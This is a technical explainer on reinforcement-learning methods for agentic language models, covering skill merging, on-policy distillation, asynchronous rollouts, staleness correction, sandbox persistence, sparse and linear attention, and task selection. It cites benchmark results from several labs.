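*Klear-AgentForge* (Klear Team, 2025) reports scores for an 8B model from Kuaishou both after supervised fine-tuning and at the end of training. The team fine-tuned the Qwen3-8B base model on about 2.4 billion tokens of example attempts. These included about 66,000 software engineering examples based on 12,000 problems from an existing dataset, which was built by inserting bugs into real projects.

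The team then used a form of GRPO to train separate copies of the model for tool use, programming contests and software engineering. The usual reward was 1 for completing a task in the correct format and 0 otherwise. Few attempts earned that reward, so the team added tool-use tasks with a known correct sequence of calls. On these tasks, the model received a reward for each call that matched the known one exactly, including every parameter. Finally, the team merged the three copies into one model.

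The table compares the results with those of Alibaba's finished version of Qwen3-8B, run without extended reasoning. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports from GitHub, and the two parts of τ-bench simulate customer service for a shop and an airline.

| Test | Alibaba's Qwen3-8B | Klear, after supervised fine-tuning | Klear, after reinforcement learning and merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 8.0 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
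| τ-bench Retail | 35.7 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| τ-bench Airline | 12.0 | 32.0 | 41.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the lead over Alibaba's version on all three tests, and for nearly all of it in software engineering. The software engineering copy scored 40.4 before merging, so reinforcement learning had added 2.2 points. With 500 tasks, one standard error is about 2 points, so this is weak evidence of a gain. The 9.5-point gain on the airline test is more substantial, although τ-bench scores vary a lot between runs and the Klear Team averaged four runs.

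One reason for the small coding gain may be a shortage of suitable tasks. During software engineering training, the average reward rose only slightly at first. It jumped after about 40 steps, when the model had seen every task once and began repeating them. Its performance on separate validation tasks then declined, which suggests that it was memorising solutions. Z.ai and Moonshot AI have invested heavily in new environments, which addresses this problem.

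Other changes raised the Klear model's score on SWE-bench Verified more than reinforcement learning did. A 32B version trained only with supervised fine-tuning scored 55.2, compared with 39.4 for the finished 8B model. Making eight attempts with the 8B model and choosing the one in which it was most confident raised its score to 45.2. On the airline test, however, the 8B model with reinforcement learning scored 41.5, while the 32B model without it scored 37.5.

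### Joining skills in one model

A flagship model has to write code, search, handle customer requests and hold an ordinary conversation, and training for one of these can damage another. The Klear Team saw an extreme case when they used their agent examples to train a version of Qwen3-8B that had already learned to reason at length. Almost all of its scores fell to zero. The model reasoned for so long before making a tool call that it used up its 64,000 output tokens without completing a task.

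Developers can train the skills together, one after another, or in separate copies of the model that they later combine. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) distinguishes two ways to combine the copies, which are merging their parameters directly and training one new model to imitate them all.

Joint training is the simplest method to describe, and Moonshot AI chose it for K3.1 Pro. The Klear Team also tried it on a small scale, alternating three updates on tool use with one on software engineering. The resulting model scored 39.6 on SWE-bench Verified and 70.8 on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool calls, compared with 39.4 and 71.5 for the merged model. The two methods worked about equally well, and training on one skill did not noticeably improve the other. Joint training also needed close monitoring to prevent a collapse.

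Merging parameters requires no further training. For each specialist *i*, the developers compute the change from the shared starting model, Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ_base, and add a weighted sum of these changes to the starting model. The Klear Team's weights were

wᵢ = ‖Δᵢ‖² / Σⱼ ‖Δⱼ‖²

where ‖Δᵢ‖ is the overall size of the change. They also filtered out changes on which the specialists disagreed in direction. Under this formula, if tool-use training moved the parameters twice as far as coding training, and these were the only two specialists, tool use would get a weight of 80% and coding 20%. This may be why merging slightly reduced the coding scores, from 40.4 to 39.4 on SWE-bench Verified and from 35.1 to 33.8 on Aider Polyglot, a test of code editing in six languages. The Klear Team suspect that the cause was the much larger number of training samples for tool use.

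The K2 Team trained five specialists in parallel with reinforcement learning, then merged their parameters into one 375B model. Four specialists covered search, knowledge work, tool use and scientific reasoning. The fifth covered both following instructions and declining questions the model can't answer. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days, and the merge took a few minutes. The merged model kept most of each specialist's gains.

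### GLM-5's sequence of stages

The GLM-5 Team trained skills one after another. After supervised fine-tuning, the model went through three stages of reinforcement learning:

| Stage | Tasks | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | mathematics, science, code, and problems solved with tools, in roughly equal amounts | judges and test systems that mark each answer right or wrong |
| Agentic | software engineering, command-line work and multi-step search | checks on the final result |
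| General | conversation, writing, translation, role-play and question answering | fixed rules and two kinds of judge model |

The training sequence moves from answers that a program can check to work whose quality is partly a matter of taste. In the general stage, the team first aimed to remove errors, such as invented facts and ignored instructions, and treated a pleasant style as secondary. They also used expert human answers as examples of good style, because training only on a model's own answers tended to make its writing wordy and formulaic.

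The GLM-5 Team saw steady gains in all four domains during the reasoning stage, when the model practised them together. But a model that later trains on conversation gets no practice at long proofs, and the updates that improve its conversation can undo some of what it learned about mathematics. The team found that this loss of earlier skills, called catastrophic forgetting, could accumulate from stage to stage, so they added a final stage designed to reverse it, called on-policy cross-stage distillation.

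### How on-policy distillation works

In off-policy distillation, a student model imitates a teacher's finished attempts. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) explains that this saves time and avoids running live environments, because the student doesn't have to make any attempts during training. The paper also explains that, as with other forms of imitation, the student learns only how to act in situations that the teacher reached.

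In on-policy distillation, the student makes the attempt, mistakes included. The teacher then reads the attempt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens in the same position. The score for the token at position *t* is

Aₜ = log [π_teacher(yₜ | hₜ) / π_student(yₜ | hₜ)]

where yₜ is the token and hₜ is everything before it. The GLM-5 Team put this score in the place of the advantage in their usual reinforcement learning formula. If the teacher finds a token more likely than the student did, its probability goes up. If the teacher finds it less likely, its probability goes down.

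Suppose a student model working on the viaduct question has found the snippet that ends before the number of arches. It has three options, each treated as a single token for simplicity. The probabilities are invented.

| Next action | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score if the student chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the page | 20% | 60% | +1.10 |
| Search again | 30% | 35% | +0.15 |
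| Guess the number | 50% | 5% | −2.30 |

The average score, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.89. Its negative, 0.89, is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the student's choices differ from the teacher's. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Because it is weighted by the student's probabilities, it most heavily penalises actions the student takes often and the teacher would hardly ever take, such as guessing in this example.

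Distillation largely avoids the credit assignment problem because the teacher scores every token, so it can give the first three searches high scores and the guess that follows a low one. It also doesn't require comparing a group of attempts at the same problem, and even a task that the student always fails produces a useful signal. The GLM-5 Team sampled 32 attempts at each problem during the reasoning stage but only one during distillation, with a batch size of 1,024.

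But the teacher's probabilities don't show whether an attempt succeeded. If the teacher would have made the same mistake, training gives the student no signal to correct it. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a run that has this limit because it switches off the grading of results during distillation. Xiaomi's earlier MiMo-V2-Flash could combine the teachers' scores with the usual advantages from final results, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

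### From one teacher to nine

GLM-5's teachers were earlier versions of the model, saved at the end of previous training stages. The practice tasks came from those versions' training sets. If the student had become worse at mathematics since the reasoning stage, it could relearn the skill from the version saved after that stage.

The same technique can combine specialists that were not trained in sequence. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot AI trained nine experts for Kimi K3, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into one model. The effort level controls how much a model reasons before it answers. With separate experts, training for brief, quick reasoning did not have to compete with training for slow, thorough reasoning.

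By late 2026 this had become a common design. Motif 3 learned from seven specialist teachers, and DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with only two, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. In each attempt the student learns from one teacher, which the developers select by task type. They can therefore improve and test the teachers separately before combining them.

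The designs differ in how much information the teacher passes on. Motif 3's teachers return only the probability of the token the student chose. DeepSeek-V4's teachers and those in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) return probabilities for the whole vocabulary. In the example above, a student that guessed would learn from the first kind of teacher only that guessing was bad, while the second kind would also show that it should have opened the page. But a vocabulary can be very large (K2-Horizon's bigger models have 250,624 entries), and handling that many probabilities for every token of every attempt takes a lot of computing resources. The Solar Open 2 developers had to solve several engineering problems to do this with a 250B model, including where to store all the teachers.

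The GLM-5 Team report that this final stage recovers earlier skills quickly, but their headline scores are for the finished model, so it is difficult to say how much skill the stage preserves. When the Klear Team combined specialists by merging their parameters, a simpler method than distillation, scores fell by about one point on each coding test. Distillation could have prevented little more than that loss, although a flagship model with many more skills may have more to lose.

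### Transfer to unfamiliar tasks, tools and harnesses

People will use an agent with tools and software that its developers never saw. If reinforcement learning taught the agent only how to operate its training environments, the gains above would be of little use with those tools.

Practice does carry over to some related tasks, including in cybersecurity. Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, but its ability to exploit them rose faster than the company expected, and its ExploitBench score went from 24.4% to 54.4%. Moonshot AI trained one version of K3.1 Pro with security material, then removed that material from mid-training and reinforcement learning for the released version. In an internal exploit test, the first version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts and the released version solved 81.0%, compared with 33.3% for K3. About 48 of the 57 points gained over K3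 therefore did not depend on the removed material. General coding practice probably produced much of that 48-point gain, unless the company's filtering missed a lot of relevant data.

The best evidence that training transfers to unfamiliar tools is DeepSeek's finding that practice with invented tools improved results on outside tests that supply their own tools, while practice with search and code alone did not. Some of what the model learned was therefore general, but it seems to have needed practice with a wide variety of tools.

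K2-Horizon had trouble with unfamiliar harness formats, which is evidence that tool-use skills don't transfer easily to new harnesses. A harness may expect tool calls in a particular notation, and a model that chooses the right search but writes it in the wrong notation gets no results. Merging five specialists did not prevent this problem, so the K2 Team used further supervised fine-tuning.

These two findings are compatible because a model can learn when to search or test its work and still fail to format its requests as a particular program requires. A model can learn a format fairly directly from examples, so this kind of failure may be easier to fix than poor judgment about what to do next.

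Changing the harness does not always lower a model's score. Kimi K3 scored 67.3% on the official DeepSWE leaderboard in mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness that by default gives the model only a command line. Z.ai's table lists K3 at 67.5%, probably the score Moonshot AI obtained in its own harness, Kimi Code. If so, the switch made almost no difference. But Moonshot AI may have used mini-SWE-agent or something similar in training, so the result does not reliably show how K3 performs in an unfamiliar harness.

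Some harnesses are better than others, so a lower score in a new harness doesn't prove that transfer failed either. The Klear Team lists SWE-bench Verified results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 ranging from 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent to 72.7% in Anthropic's own harness. Adding a single text-replacement tool to mini-SWE-agent raised the model's score there to 67.0% and cut the average attempt from 79 turns to 67. To measure transfer properly, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning in a harness not used in its training.

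## Faster training when attempts are long

Z.ai and Moonshot AI improved GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro largely by training existing models for longer. How much reinforcement learning a company can do depends on how quickly its model completes attempts. Agents' attempts are slow and vary widely in length. An agent may need five turns to fix one bug and 300 to fix another.

The simplest training loop is synchronous. The model makes a batch of attempts, training waits for the last one to end, the optimizer updates the parameters, and the next batch begins. Suppose 64 workers make one attempt each, and 63 finish in 10 minutes while one takes 60. The workers are then busy for 63 × 10 + 60 = 690 of the 64 × 60 = 3,840 available minutes, or 18% of the time. Larger batches make such delays more likely. If one attempt in 64 is this slow, a batch of 64 has about a 63% chance of containing at least one,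 and a batch of 256 has a 98% chance.

Training time depends on how many attempts the system completes per hour and how many the model needs to reach a given score. Using the hardware better increases attempts per hour, while a better learning method reduces the number needed. A change can improve one and worsen the other. For example, if a new system completes twice as many attempts per hour but the model needs 30% more of them, training is only about 1.5 times as fast.

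### Generating and training at the same time

*GLM-5* describes an asynchronous training system, which runs generation and training continuously on separate GPUs. When a worker finishes an attempt, it starts another. Once there are enough finished attempts, the training GPUs use them to update the model, and after every few updates they send the new parameters to the generating GPUs. In the example above, 63 workers would begin new attempts after 10 minutes, and the slow attempt would delay only its own worker.

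Z.ai built the system on slime, its open-source framework for reinforcement learning. A central program manages more than 1,000 attempts at once and controls how many come from each kind of task, because tasks with short attempts would otherwise fill most of every batch. Each kind of task runs as a separate service that sends requests to the model, so developers can add a new kind without changing the training code.

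The framework also speeds up the slow attempts themselves. It generates text with 8-bit numbers, which take less time to process than the usual 16-bit ones. It also uses multi-token prediction, in which a small extra part of the model proposes several tokens and the full model checks them together. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5 accepted an average of 2.76 tokens at a time. Multi-token prediction helps slow attempts most, because they often run when few other attempts are using the hardware.

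To handle long histories, the system also reads text and generates new tokens on separate machines, so one agent's huge tool output does not delay other agents that are generating tokens. It sends all requests from one attempt to the same group of GPUs, which still hold the results of processing its earlier text, so each turn mainly requires processing the new text rather than the whole history.

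### Pausing unfinished attempts

Some attempts will be unfinished when the parameters change. Discarding them would waste computation and remove mostly the longest ones, so the model would train less on tasks that need long attempts.

The alternative, called partial rollout, is to save an unfinished attempt and let the updated model continue it. *APRIL* (2025) describes a version included in slime. The system starts more attempts than it needs, stops those still running once the batch is full, and saves them to resume in the next round. GLM-5's agent training also lets attempts continue across updates, so the generating GPUs may receive new parameters several times during a single attempt.

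Moonshot AI used partial rollouts for Kimi K3, but generation and training took turns on the same GPUs, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a commentary on the technical report. Generation stopped once a set fraction of the attempts had finished, and the rest resumed in the next round. This kept experiments with a million tokens of context within a few hundred GPUs. If the 64 workers in the example paused every 10 minutes, they would be busy for nearly all of the generation time. The slow attempt would be spread over six rounds, with up to six versions of the model generating parts of it.

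A model caches intermediate results for the text it has already processed. These results depend on the model's parameters, so they are out of date when an attempt resumes after an update. *[WIP] Partial Rollout vs Consistent Rollout in LLM RL*, Tong, Li and Sheng (2026) distinguishes two ways to handle the old cache. The system can recompute it with the new parameters, which means reprocessing the whole history after each update. Or it can keep the old cache, which is faster but makes the new model continue from results that an older version computed.

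### Correcting for stale attempts

All these methods produce stale attempts, made wholly or partly by older versions of the model. Staleness is the number of updates between the older version and the current one. Training on a stale attempt adjusts the current model based on choices it might no longer make.

The GLM-5 Team record every model version that contributed to an attempt and discard the attempt if the oldest is more than τ updates behind. With τ = 5, they would discard an attempt begun at version 12 when training is at version 18. Long attempts are again the most likely to be discarded, so a strict limit would bring back the loss of practice that partial rollouts avoid. The team also reset the optimizer each time the generating GPUs receive new parameters. The optimizer is the part of the training program that sets the size of each parameter change, partly from past updates.

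For the attempts that remain, the team correct for staleness one token at a time. The usual GRPO formula compares the current model with the single older version that made the attempt. When several versions made it, an exact comparison would require keeping all of them and running each one again. The GLM-5 system instead records each token's probability when the model writes it, and calculates

ρₜ = π_θ(yₜ | hₜ) / π_rollout(yₜ | hₜ)

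where π_θ is the current model's probability for the token and π_rollout is the recorded one. If ρₜ lies between 1 − ε_low and 1 + ε_high, the token's update is multiplied by ρₜ. Otherwise the token has no effect.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used limits of 0.7 and 6 for mathematics with tools. A token written with a probability of 0.10 would count only while the current model gave it a probability between 0.07 and 0.60. If the probability had fallen to 0.04 and the attempt was successful, standard clipping would still push it back up, but this method ignores the token. It gives up some useful corrections to avoid large updates based on choices that the current model would rarely make.

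The ratio makes sense only if both probabilities refer to the same token. The same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. "Tarnholm", for example, might be split into "Tarn" and "holm" or into "Tar" and "nholm". If the generating software passes on only the finished text, the training software may split it differently and compare probabilities for different tokens. The GLM-5 Team avoid this by recording the exact tokens generated.

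### What replaces the group average

GLM-5's agent training still compared several attempts at each task, which brings back some of the waiting. If the 64 workers are making eight attempts at each of eight tasks, the seven attempts that share a task with the slow one finish in 10 minutes, then wait another 50 and become staler as they wait.

In Hou and colleagues' single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO), the model attempts each task only once, so training can use each attempt as soon as it ends. A value model, similar to PPO's critic, replaces the group average. It predicts the reward, and a rise or fall in that prediction indicates whether a choice helped. Z.ai used SAO for GLM-5.2 and, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, again for GLM-5.3.

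In the earlier viaduct example, two of eight attempts succeeded. An ideal value model would have learned the success rate at each point and would make these predictions:

| Choice | Predicted reward before | Predicted reward after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the lighthouse's designer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Pick the engineer | 0.25 | 0.67 | +0.42 |
| Pick the painter | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
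| Open the viaduct page | 0.67 | 1 | +0.33 |
| Guess from the broken-off snippet | 0.67 | 0 | −0.67 |

The advantage of a token combines the change at that point with later changes:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here δₜ is the change in predicted reward (plus any actual reward received at that point), and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later changes count for less. The formula leaves out discounting for simplicity. SAO sets λ very close to 1 and adjusts it for the length of the attempt, so that for the first token, a change at the end counts about half as much as an immediate one. In the attempt that picked the engineer and then guessed, the correct pick would get an advantage between −0.25 and +0.07, depending on how soon the guess followed, and the guess would get −0.67. GRPO would have given the pick and the guess the same penalty.

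SAO leaves tool outputs out of this calculation. It compares the value model's prediction at the last token of one action directly with its prediction at the first token of the next action. The value model still processes the tool output in between.

### What SAO's experiments measured

Hou and colleagues compared SAO with GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each batch contained 128 attempts, with one attempt at each of 128 tasks under SAO and eight attempts at each of 16 tasks under GRPO. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four mathematics tests in which the model could run Python.

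| Training | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT November 2025 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 |
| Standard GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
| GRPO with the new staleness correction | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 |

The staleness correction helped more, adding 8 to 16 points to GRPO. Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and the table shows its last scores before that, so much of this gain came from training for longer. Switching to single attempts with a value model added about 4 more points. The two corrected methods were about equal for the first 400 steps, and SAO pulled ahead only after that.

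On SWE-bench Verified, the starting model scored 23.0%, corrected GRPO 27.0% and SAO 29.8%. SAO's lead over corrected GRPO is 14 of the 500 tasks, which could be due to chance. The mathematics results are more convincing because each test's score is averaged over 4 to 16 runs.

Single attempts helped only with a good value model. When Hou and colleagues replaced the value model with the average of the last eight rewards on the same task, the main model scored 79.8 on AIME and 55.3 on BeyondAIME, about the same as before reinforcement learning. They trained the value model on a large amount of data in advance, updated it twice for every update of the main model, and froze its attention layers, where training had been unstable. With one update instead of two, the BeyondAIME score fell from 74.8 to 69.8.

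*Li²SAO* (2026) confirms that this preparation matters. Its lighter version of SAO, without the large-scale advance training, learned more slowly than GRPO at first because the value model's early predictions were poor. The paper proposes starting with group comparisons and switching to single attempts once the value model is accurate enough. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026), which also trains coding agents with SAO, calls that choice "a reasonable engineering trade-off" and not evidence that SAO is better than GRPO in general.

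Both methods used the same number of attempts per step, so SAO's higher scores mean it learned more from each attempt. SAO should also reduce waiting, but the value model adds computation and roughly doubles the memory needed during training. Hou and colleagues report no throughput figures, so it is unclear whether SAO shortens total training time.

### The reported speedup for GLM-5.3

The research firm SemiAnalysis, citing Z.ai's announcement, reports that system-level optimisations raised the end-to-end throughput of reinforcement learning for GLM-5.3 by more than 2.3 times. SemiAnalysis does not state the baseline. It is probably the system used for GLM-5.2, but it could also be an unoptimised version of the new system.

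If throughput means attempts per hour, the same number of attempts would take about 43% as long. The throughput figure doesn't measure how much the model learned from each attempt. Higher throughput doesn't directly explain GLM-5.3's higher scores, but it would have let Z.ai do more than twice as much training on the same hardware.

SemiAnalysis also reports that Z.ai reduced the difference between the log-probabilities computed by its generating and training software to about one part in ten million. Two programs can give slightly different probabilities for the same token even with identical parameters. The staleness correction would treat that difference as a change in the model, so a smaller difference makes the correction more accurate.

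### Kimi K3's persistent sandboxes

Pausing a search agent mainly means saving its text. Pausing a coding agent also means saving its sandbox, an isolated computer with edited files, installed packages and perhaps a running program. If the sandbox is lost during the pause, the updated model cannot continue the work. Moonshot AI therefore trained Kimi K3 with "persistent rollout and sandbox states".

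The software for this is AgentENV, which its kvcache-ai page describes as a platform for running agent environments at scale. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. Moonshot AI previously used containers, which share one kernel, and found that agents could crash or lock them up. In a virtual machine, an agent can mount disks or start further virtual machines without affecting other sandboxes.

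When AgentENV pauses a sandbox, it saves the state of the processor and devices, the memory and the disk. To save time, it copies only the parts of memory that have changed since the last save. All recent disk changes are already in a separate top layer, so AgentENV closes that layer and puts an empty one on top. When the sandbox resumes, its virtual machine continues from the saved state with its programs still running. It reads the saved memory directly and makes private copies only of the parts it changes, so many sandboxes started from the same state can share one copy.

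A paused sandbox uses no processor time or memory. Sandboxes can spend about 98% of their lifetime waiting for the model, which would leave 72 seconds of activity in an hour-long attempt. According to codepointer, saving a sandbox takes 133 milliseconds and resuming it takes 49.

AgentENV can also fork a sandbox, starting independent copies from its current state. Moonshot AI graded work in these copies, so a test that deleted a file or changed a setting would not damage the original. Regular saves let an attempt recover after a failure.

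Training and evaluation created 51,219,741 sandboxes from 1,505,678 disk images, or about 34 per image. Because most sandboxes are idle at any moment, those on one machine can be allocated more memory in total than the machine has. Codepointer, citing the Kimi K3 report, gives a maximum ratio of allocated to physical memory of 6.5, while kvcache-ai gives 9.6 in production, so the ratio evidently depends on the workload or the software version.

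The effect of faster sandboxes on training time is less clear. *NitroBox* describes creating, running and resetting containers as an important part of the time spent on attempts. But *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that setting up and checking the sandbox takes relatively little time on average, though occasionally a great deal. In *Sandman* (2026), a service that prepared sandboxes in advance shortened the wait for grading but reserved more processor time, and paired training runs did not establish a lasting speedup. AgentENV may therefore help more by making long pauses practical than by saving a fraction of a second at each start.

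### Cheaper attention

Long attempts also require more computation per token. In a standard attention layer, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so a token at position 100,000 requires about ten times as many comparisons as one at position 10,000. The key-value cache grows with every token, which limits how many attempts fit on a GPU at once.

DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) compares each token with fewer of the earlier ones. A small indexer quickly scores the earlier tokens, and the full attention calculation then uses only the highest-scoring ones. GLM-5 keeps 2,048 of them, which is less than 2% of a 128,000-token history. The GLM-5 Team report that DSA cuts attention computation on long sequences by about 1.5 to 2 times. This saving is much smaller than the reduction in tokens, partly because the indexer still has to score the whole history. The whole training run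 speeds up by less, because DSA reduces only the attention computation.

The GLM-5 Team added DSA to an existing model with 20 billion tokens of further training, and quality stayed about the same. On tests with 128,000 tokens of context, one question-answering score rose from 79.7 to 86.0 and another fell from 66.3 to 63.0.

However, the indexer made reinforcement learning unstable. Some fast programs for selecting the top 2,048 tokens can give slightly different results each time, so the model may attend to different tokens during training than it did when generating the text. With these programs, performance dropped sharply after only a few steps. The team switched to a slower program that always gives the same result, and stopped updating the indexer during reinforcement learning.

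Z.ai later reduced the indexer's computation with a method called IndexShare. The hosting company Baseten explains that neighbouring layers select 70% to 100% of the same tokens. One layer in every four therefore runs the indexer, and the next three reuse its selection. With a million tokens of context, this cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9. Compared with ordinary DSA, the model processes input 1.82 times as fast and generates output 1.48 times as fast.

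Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) avoids a growing cache. Each of the parallel attention heads in a layer keeps a fixed-size table of 128 × 128 numbers. For each new token, the head first shrinks the stored values at rates the model computes from the token. It then removes part of what the table holds for similar content and writes the new information. The work per token stays the same however long the attempt becomes.

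A table of fixed size cannot preserve every detail of a million tokens, so Kimi K3 uses KDA in 69 of its 93 attention layers and full attention, which covers the whole history, in the other 24. The developers of the inference software SGLang calculate that the cache grows by 27 kilobytes per token, or about 27 gigabytes over a million-token attempt. With full attention in all 93 layers, it would grow by 105 kilobytes per token, or about 105 gigabytes. The KDA tables add about 0.2 gigabytes per attempt, so for attempts shorter than about 3,000 tokens the design uses more memory than full attention in every layer would.

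The effect on speed also depends on length. In Kimi Linear, a smaller experimental model from 2025, KDA made output up to six times faster with a million tokens of input, according to *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works*. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes a model with the same ratio of three KDA layers to one full-attention layer, designed to need about a quarter of the memory and computation of a model using only full attention.

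KDA makes it harder to reuse earlier work, because each new token overwrites the table. The developers of vLLM (2026), another program for running models, call this the hardest part of supporting Kimi K3. A full-attention cache has a separate entry for every token, so the software can return to any earlier point. With KDA, it can return only to points where it saved a copy of the table, so Kimi K3's software saves copies at intervals. Codepointer gives the example of a coding agent with a history of 400,000 tokens and 4,000 new ones. If the software has a saved copy for the history, the model processes only the new tokens. Otherwise it has to read the whole history again.

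## Learning from fewer attempts and with smaller models

Faster systems produce more attempts per hour. Training also takes less compute if the model needs fewer attempts to learn. In an ordinary GRPO run, many attempts contribute nothing to learning because they belong to a zero-variance group, in which every attempt earned the same reward.

If the model succeeds at a task with probability *p* and makes G independent attempts, the chance of a zero-variance group is

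*p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ

If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, the chance that all eight attempts in a group fail is 0.98⁸, or about 85%, and the chance that all eight succeed is negligible. For a search agent, every search in the group has been run and paid for by the time these outcomes are known.

| Success rate | Zero-variance groups, 4 attempts | Zero-variance groups, 8 attempts | Attempts per useful group of 4 | Attempts per useful group of 8 |
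|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 92% | 85% | 52 | 54 |
| 5% or 95% | 81% | 66% | 22 | 24 |
| 20% or 80% | 41% | 17% | 7 | 10 |
| 50% | 13% | 1% | 5 | 8 |

A common remedy, dynamic sampling, discards these groups and draws more tasks until useful groups fill the batch, but the discarded attempts still cost money. Removing very easy and very hard tasks before training saves attempts, but a task that is too hard at the start may become useful once the model has improved.

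### Recycling tasks

Coelho and colleagues therefore put such tasks back. Their method, query recycling, starts with a pool of 10,000 synthetic search questions. Each round draws 64 questions and makes four attempts at each. The update uses the attempts at up to 32 questions with mixed results, and those questions leave the pool. The rest stay and may be drawn again. Ordinary GRPO draws 32 questions per round, uses them all up whether or not they produced a signal, and repeats questions only after going through the whole pool.

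The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on seven question-answering datasets. Each reinforcement learning run used about 84,500 attempts.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 59.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.2 | 64.1 |
| Then GRPO | 64.9 | 68.7 |
| Then GRPO with twice as many questions per round | 64.1 | 69.7 |
| The same, with recycling | 66.0 | 71.3 |

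Recycling beat GRPO by 1.1 points on the smaller model and 2.6 on the larger one with the same number of attempts. The standard errors are about 0.2 points, but they appear to come from repeating the tests, not the training, so the 1.1-point gain could be luck. The clearest saving came from halving the group size. With recycling, the 1.7B model reached the same average with four attempts per question as with eight.

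By the end of training, about three quarters of the useful groups came from questions that had earlier produced no signal. About 40% of these questions had previously looked too easy. The model may have become worse at some of them, but chance also contributes, because a model that answers a question correctly 70% of the time gets all four attempts right 24% of the time.

### Choosing tasks near the edge of the model's ability

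Recycling recovers questions but still pays for each uninformative group. Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Mixed Groups*, try to avoid those groups with a method called RIDGE, which predicts which tasks will give mixed results. It estimates the success rate for each task as

μ = (successes + ½) / (attempts + 1)

The estimated success rate is 25% after one failure, 5.6% after eight and 2.9% after 16. The observed success rate is zero in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell a task that has failed once from one that always fails.

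RIDGE then draws tasks with probabilities based on the weight

*w* = exp(−(μ − *m*)² / 2(τ² + *v*)) / (*c* √(τ² + *v*))

Here *m* is a target success rate, τ is the width of the band around it, *v* is the uncertainty (variance) of the estimate, and *c* is the average number of tool calls the task has needed. With a target of 45% and a width of 12%, a task with three successes in eight attempts has about 36 times the weight of one with eight failures. If the first task takes twice as many tool calls as the second, it has about 18 times the weight.

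After each round of training, the target moves a fifth of the way towards the average estimate for the tasks that just gave mixed results. Zero-variance groups update the estimates for their own tasks but do not move the target.

Duncun and colleagues tested RIDGE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a local copy of Wikipedia. The scores are exact-match percentages, averaged over four multi-hop datasets and three training runs.

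| Method | Exact match | Tool calls, compared with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 26.9 | 1.00 |
| Dynamic sampling | 27.7 | 1.71 |
| Fixed target of 50% | 29.0 | 1.19 |
| RIDGE | 30.6 | 1.15 |

RIDGE used 33% fewer tool calls than dynamic sampling but 15% more than plain GRPO. RIDGE draws 256 tasks to fill a batch of 128, so the 15% increase is surprisingly small. This may be because RIDGE made fewer updates than GRPO.

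Most of the benefit was on questions that need several pages. RIDGE led GRPO by 5.3 points on HotpotQA questions with three or more supporting pages, but the two were within a point of each other on single-page questions. The formula also treats attempts as independent. On the web, eight attempts may all fail because the model opened the same unhelpful page each time, which would make the estimate fall too far.

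Better task selection can't help much if the model fails every task of some kind. *ARISE* (Feng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing the attempts. A second model reads recent attempts and writes criteria for good behaviour, each paired with advice on how to meet it. The agent sees the advice as long as it rarely meets the criterion, and the system drops the criterion once the agent meets it reliably. The agent also earns credit for meeting a criterion, so attempts that all fail the task can still receive different advantages. Task selection favours behaviours that the agent gets right about a third of the time.

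With this method, Qwen3.5-27B rose from 23.4% to 45.6% on SkillsBench, a test of specialised workflows. By step 50 it had matched the score that training on final results alone reached at step 150. Both used the same number of attempts per step, so the method needed a third as many attempts to reach that score, although the models that write and check the criteria use additional compute.

### Mercor's professional tasks

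Learning more from each task matters most when experts have to write the tasks. Mercor hires bankers, consultants and lawyers to write them. Its paper *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* reports that the company licenses more than 50,000 tasks to customers, so its training results also serve as advertising for its product.

The company's test, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Each takes place in a simulated company with documents, spreadsheets and email. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the task's rubric.

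Mercor has reported three rounds of training, none of them on tasks from the test itself:

| Date (2026) | Model | Training tasks | Result on APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | GLM-4.6 (355B) | 874 | Pass rate "nearly doubled" from 3.8% |
| February | GLM-4.7 (355B) | almost 2,000 | From 17th to 4th place by average score; 26.6% pass rate in corporate law |
| September | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 1,928 | Pass rate rose from 16.11% to 27.29% |
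| September | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1,928 | Pass rate rose by 10 to 12 points |

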